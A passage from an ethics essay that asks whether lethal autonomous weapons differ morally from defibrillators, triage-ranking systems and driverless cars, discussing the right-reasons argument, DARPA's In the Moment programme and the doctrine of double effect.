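| Anti-personnel weapon | Yes | The target has done neither. Civilians nearby may be safer | Potentially with every target | Only if someone is watching and can call it off |

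A public defibrillator measures the heart's rhythm and determines whether a shock could help. If it gets this wrong, the patient may die. But nobody wants the machine to care about the patient, and it would be cruel to make the patient wait for one that did. So letting a machine without moral reasons make a life-or-death decision is not wrong in itself. The defibrillator's decision is easy to accept because it is medical and nobody else loses anything if the patient lives.

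Ranking casualties is different. Suppose the shelling of the town has left three people badly wounded and one surgeon to treat them. The first needs four hours of surgery, and the other two need two hours each. Each will die unless their surgery is finished within four hours, so she can save either the first or the other two. Many people would say she should save the two. If the first were a child, or had been on the table before the others arrived, some medics would change their minds, but others wouldn't.

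The Geneva Conventions allow only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. This is a good rule, and it clearly makes it irrelevant whether a patient is an enemy prisoner. But when three patients all need urgent care, the rule doesn't settle whether to treat two of them before the third. So if the ethics of combat can't be codified, the ethics of triage probably can't be either, though a machine might learn either one from examples.

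DARPA set up its In the Moment programme in 2022 for decisions like the surgeon's, in which experienced people disagree and there is no agreed right answer to score an algorithm against. The programme instead studies how closely an algorithm's priorities match those of human decision-makers, and whether people are more willing to delegate to one that matches. This is worth studying because a medic should know the priorities of an algorithm she delegates to. But her willingness to delegate wouldn't show that those priorities were right, since a medic who gives up on old patients too quickly may be happiest with an algorithm that does the same.

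The right-reasons argument also seems to condemn the ranking system. As Dombrovszki quotes it, the requirement is to act for the right reasons "in deciding matters of life and death", and the system decides such matters whenever there are too few surgeons. The casualty it ranks last has a better complaint than the man carrying shells on the hillside. He may be a baker who was hurt on his way to work, and he has done nothing to lose his claim to be saved. If the man carrying shells should have his fate decided by someone who understands what a life is worth, it is hard to see why the baker should not.

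Ordinary intuitions may not support a sharp line between the weapon and the ranking system either. Bigman (2018) suggests that people may dislike machines making moral decisions because they think morality requires a mind that can both think and feel. That objection would apply equally to both systems.

### When killing is the purpose

Purves and colleagues could reply that the baker's wounds kill him, not the triage system. This reply doesn't work for cars, because a car does kill the pedestrian it hits. To exclude cars, they could limit the requirement to intentional killing, which is close to what they mean when they say that cars exist for peaceful purposes. Many people already agree with the doctrine of double effect that causing a death intentionally is harder to justify than causing one that is only foreseen.

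Dombrovszki thinks this difference in purpose explains much of the hostility to the weapons but doesn't justify it. He says an army in a just war may deploy them to protect civilians and to bring peace sooner. That is true of the commander's further aim, but the two machines still differ in how they do good. She protects the town by killing the man with the shells, whereas no taxi gets its passenger to the station by killing a pedestrian.

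The difference doesn't depend on the machine's inner workings, though. Dombrovszki points out that an army could put software written for cars into its fighting vehicles. If a captain sends a driverless truck into a column of enemy soldiers, her intention makes it a weapon, even though its program hasn't changed.

This is a problem for the right-reasons argument. If the weapon has no intentions, only the commander could have intended to kill the man on the hillside, and she had a good reason. If she didn't intend his death, because only the machine selected him, then nobody did, and a requirement that covers only intentional killing doesn't apply.

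The authors could avoid this by saying that when someone sets out to have people killed, whatever picks the victims must also act for the right reasons. That would rule out the weapon but not the car, the ranking system or the defibrillator. But this is a new principle, and they would have to explain why the commander's intention to kill means the machine must have the right reasons too, even when hers are good. Dombrovszki thinks it is plausibly enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention. He argues that responsibility in an army lies with commanders instead of soldiers. That goes too far, because a soldier who murders prisoners on orders is also guilty. He needs only the weaker claim that a commander's reasons can be enough when the thing carrying out her order has none.

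He is less convincing when he says that a weapon's resemblance to a sociopath is "not a bug, but a feature", because armies want machines that follow directions precisely. A ruler who wanted to massacre protesters would want such machines too. The objection that machines can't refuse such orders separates weapons from taxis and defibrillators better than the right-reasons argument does, because it concerns what a ruler could do with the machines. But it also applies to some medical machines. A government could set a ranking system to put patients from a rebellious district last, and the system would do so nationwide, while some of the nurses it replaced would have treated those patients anyway.
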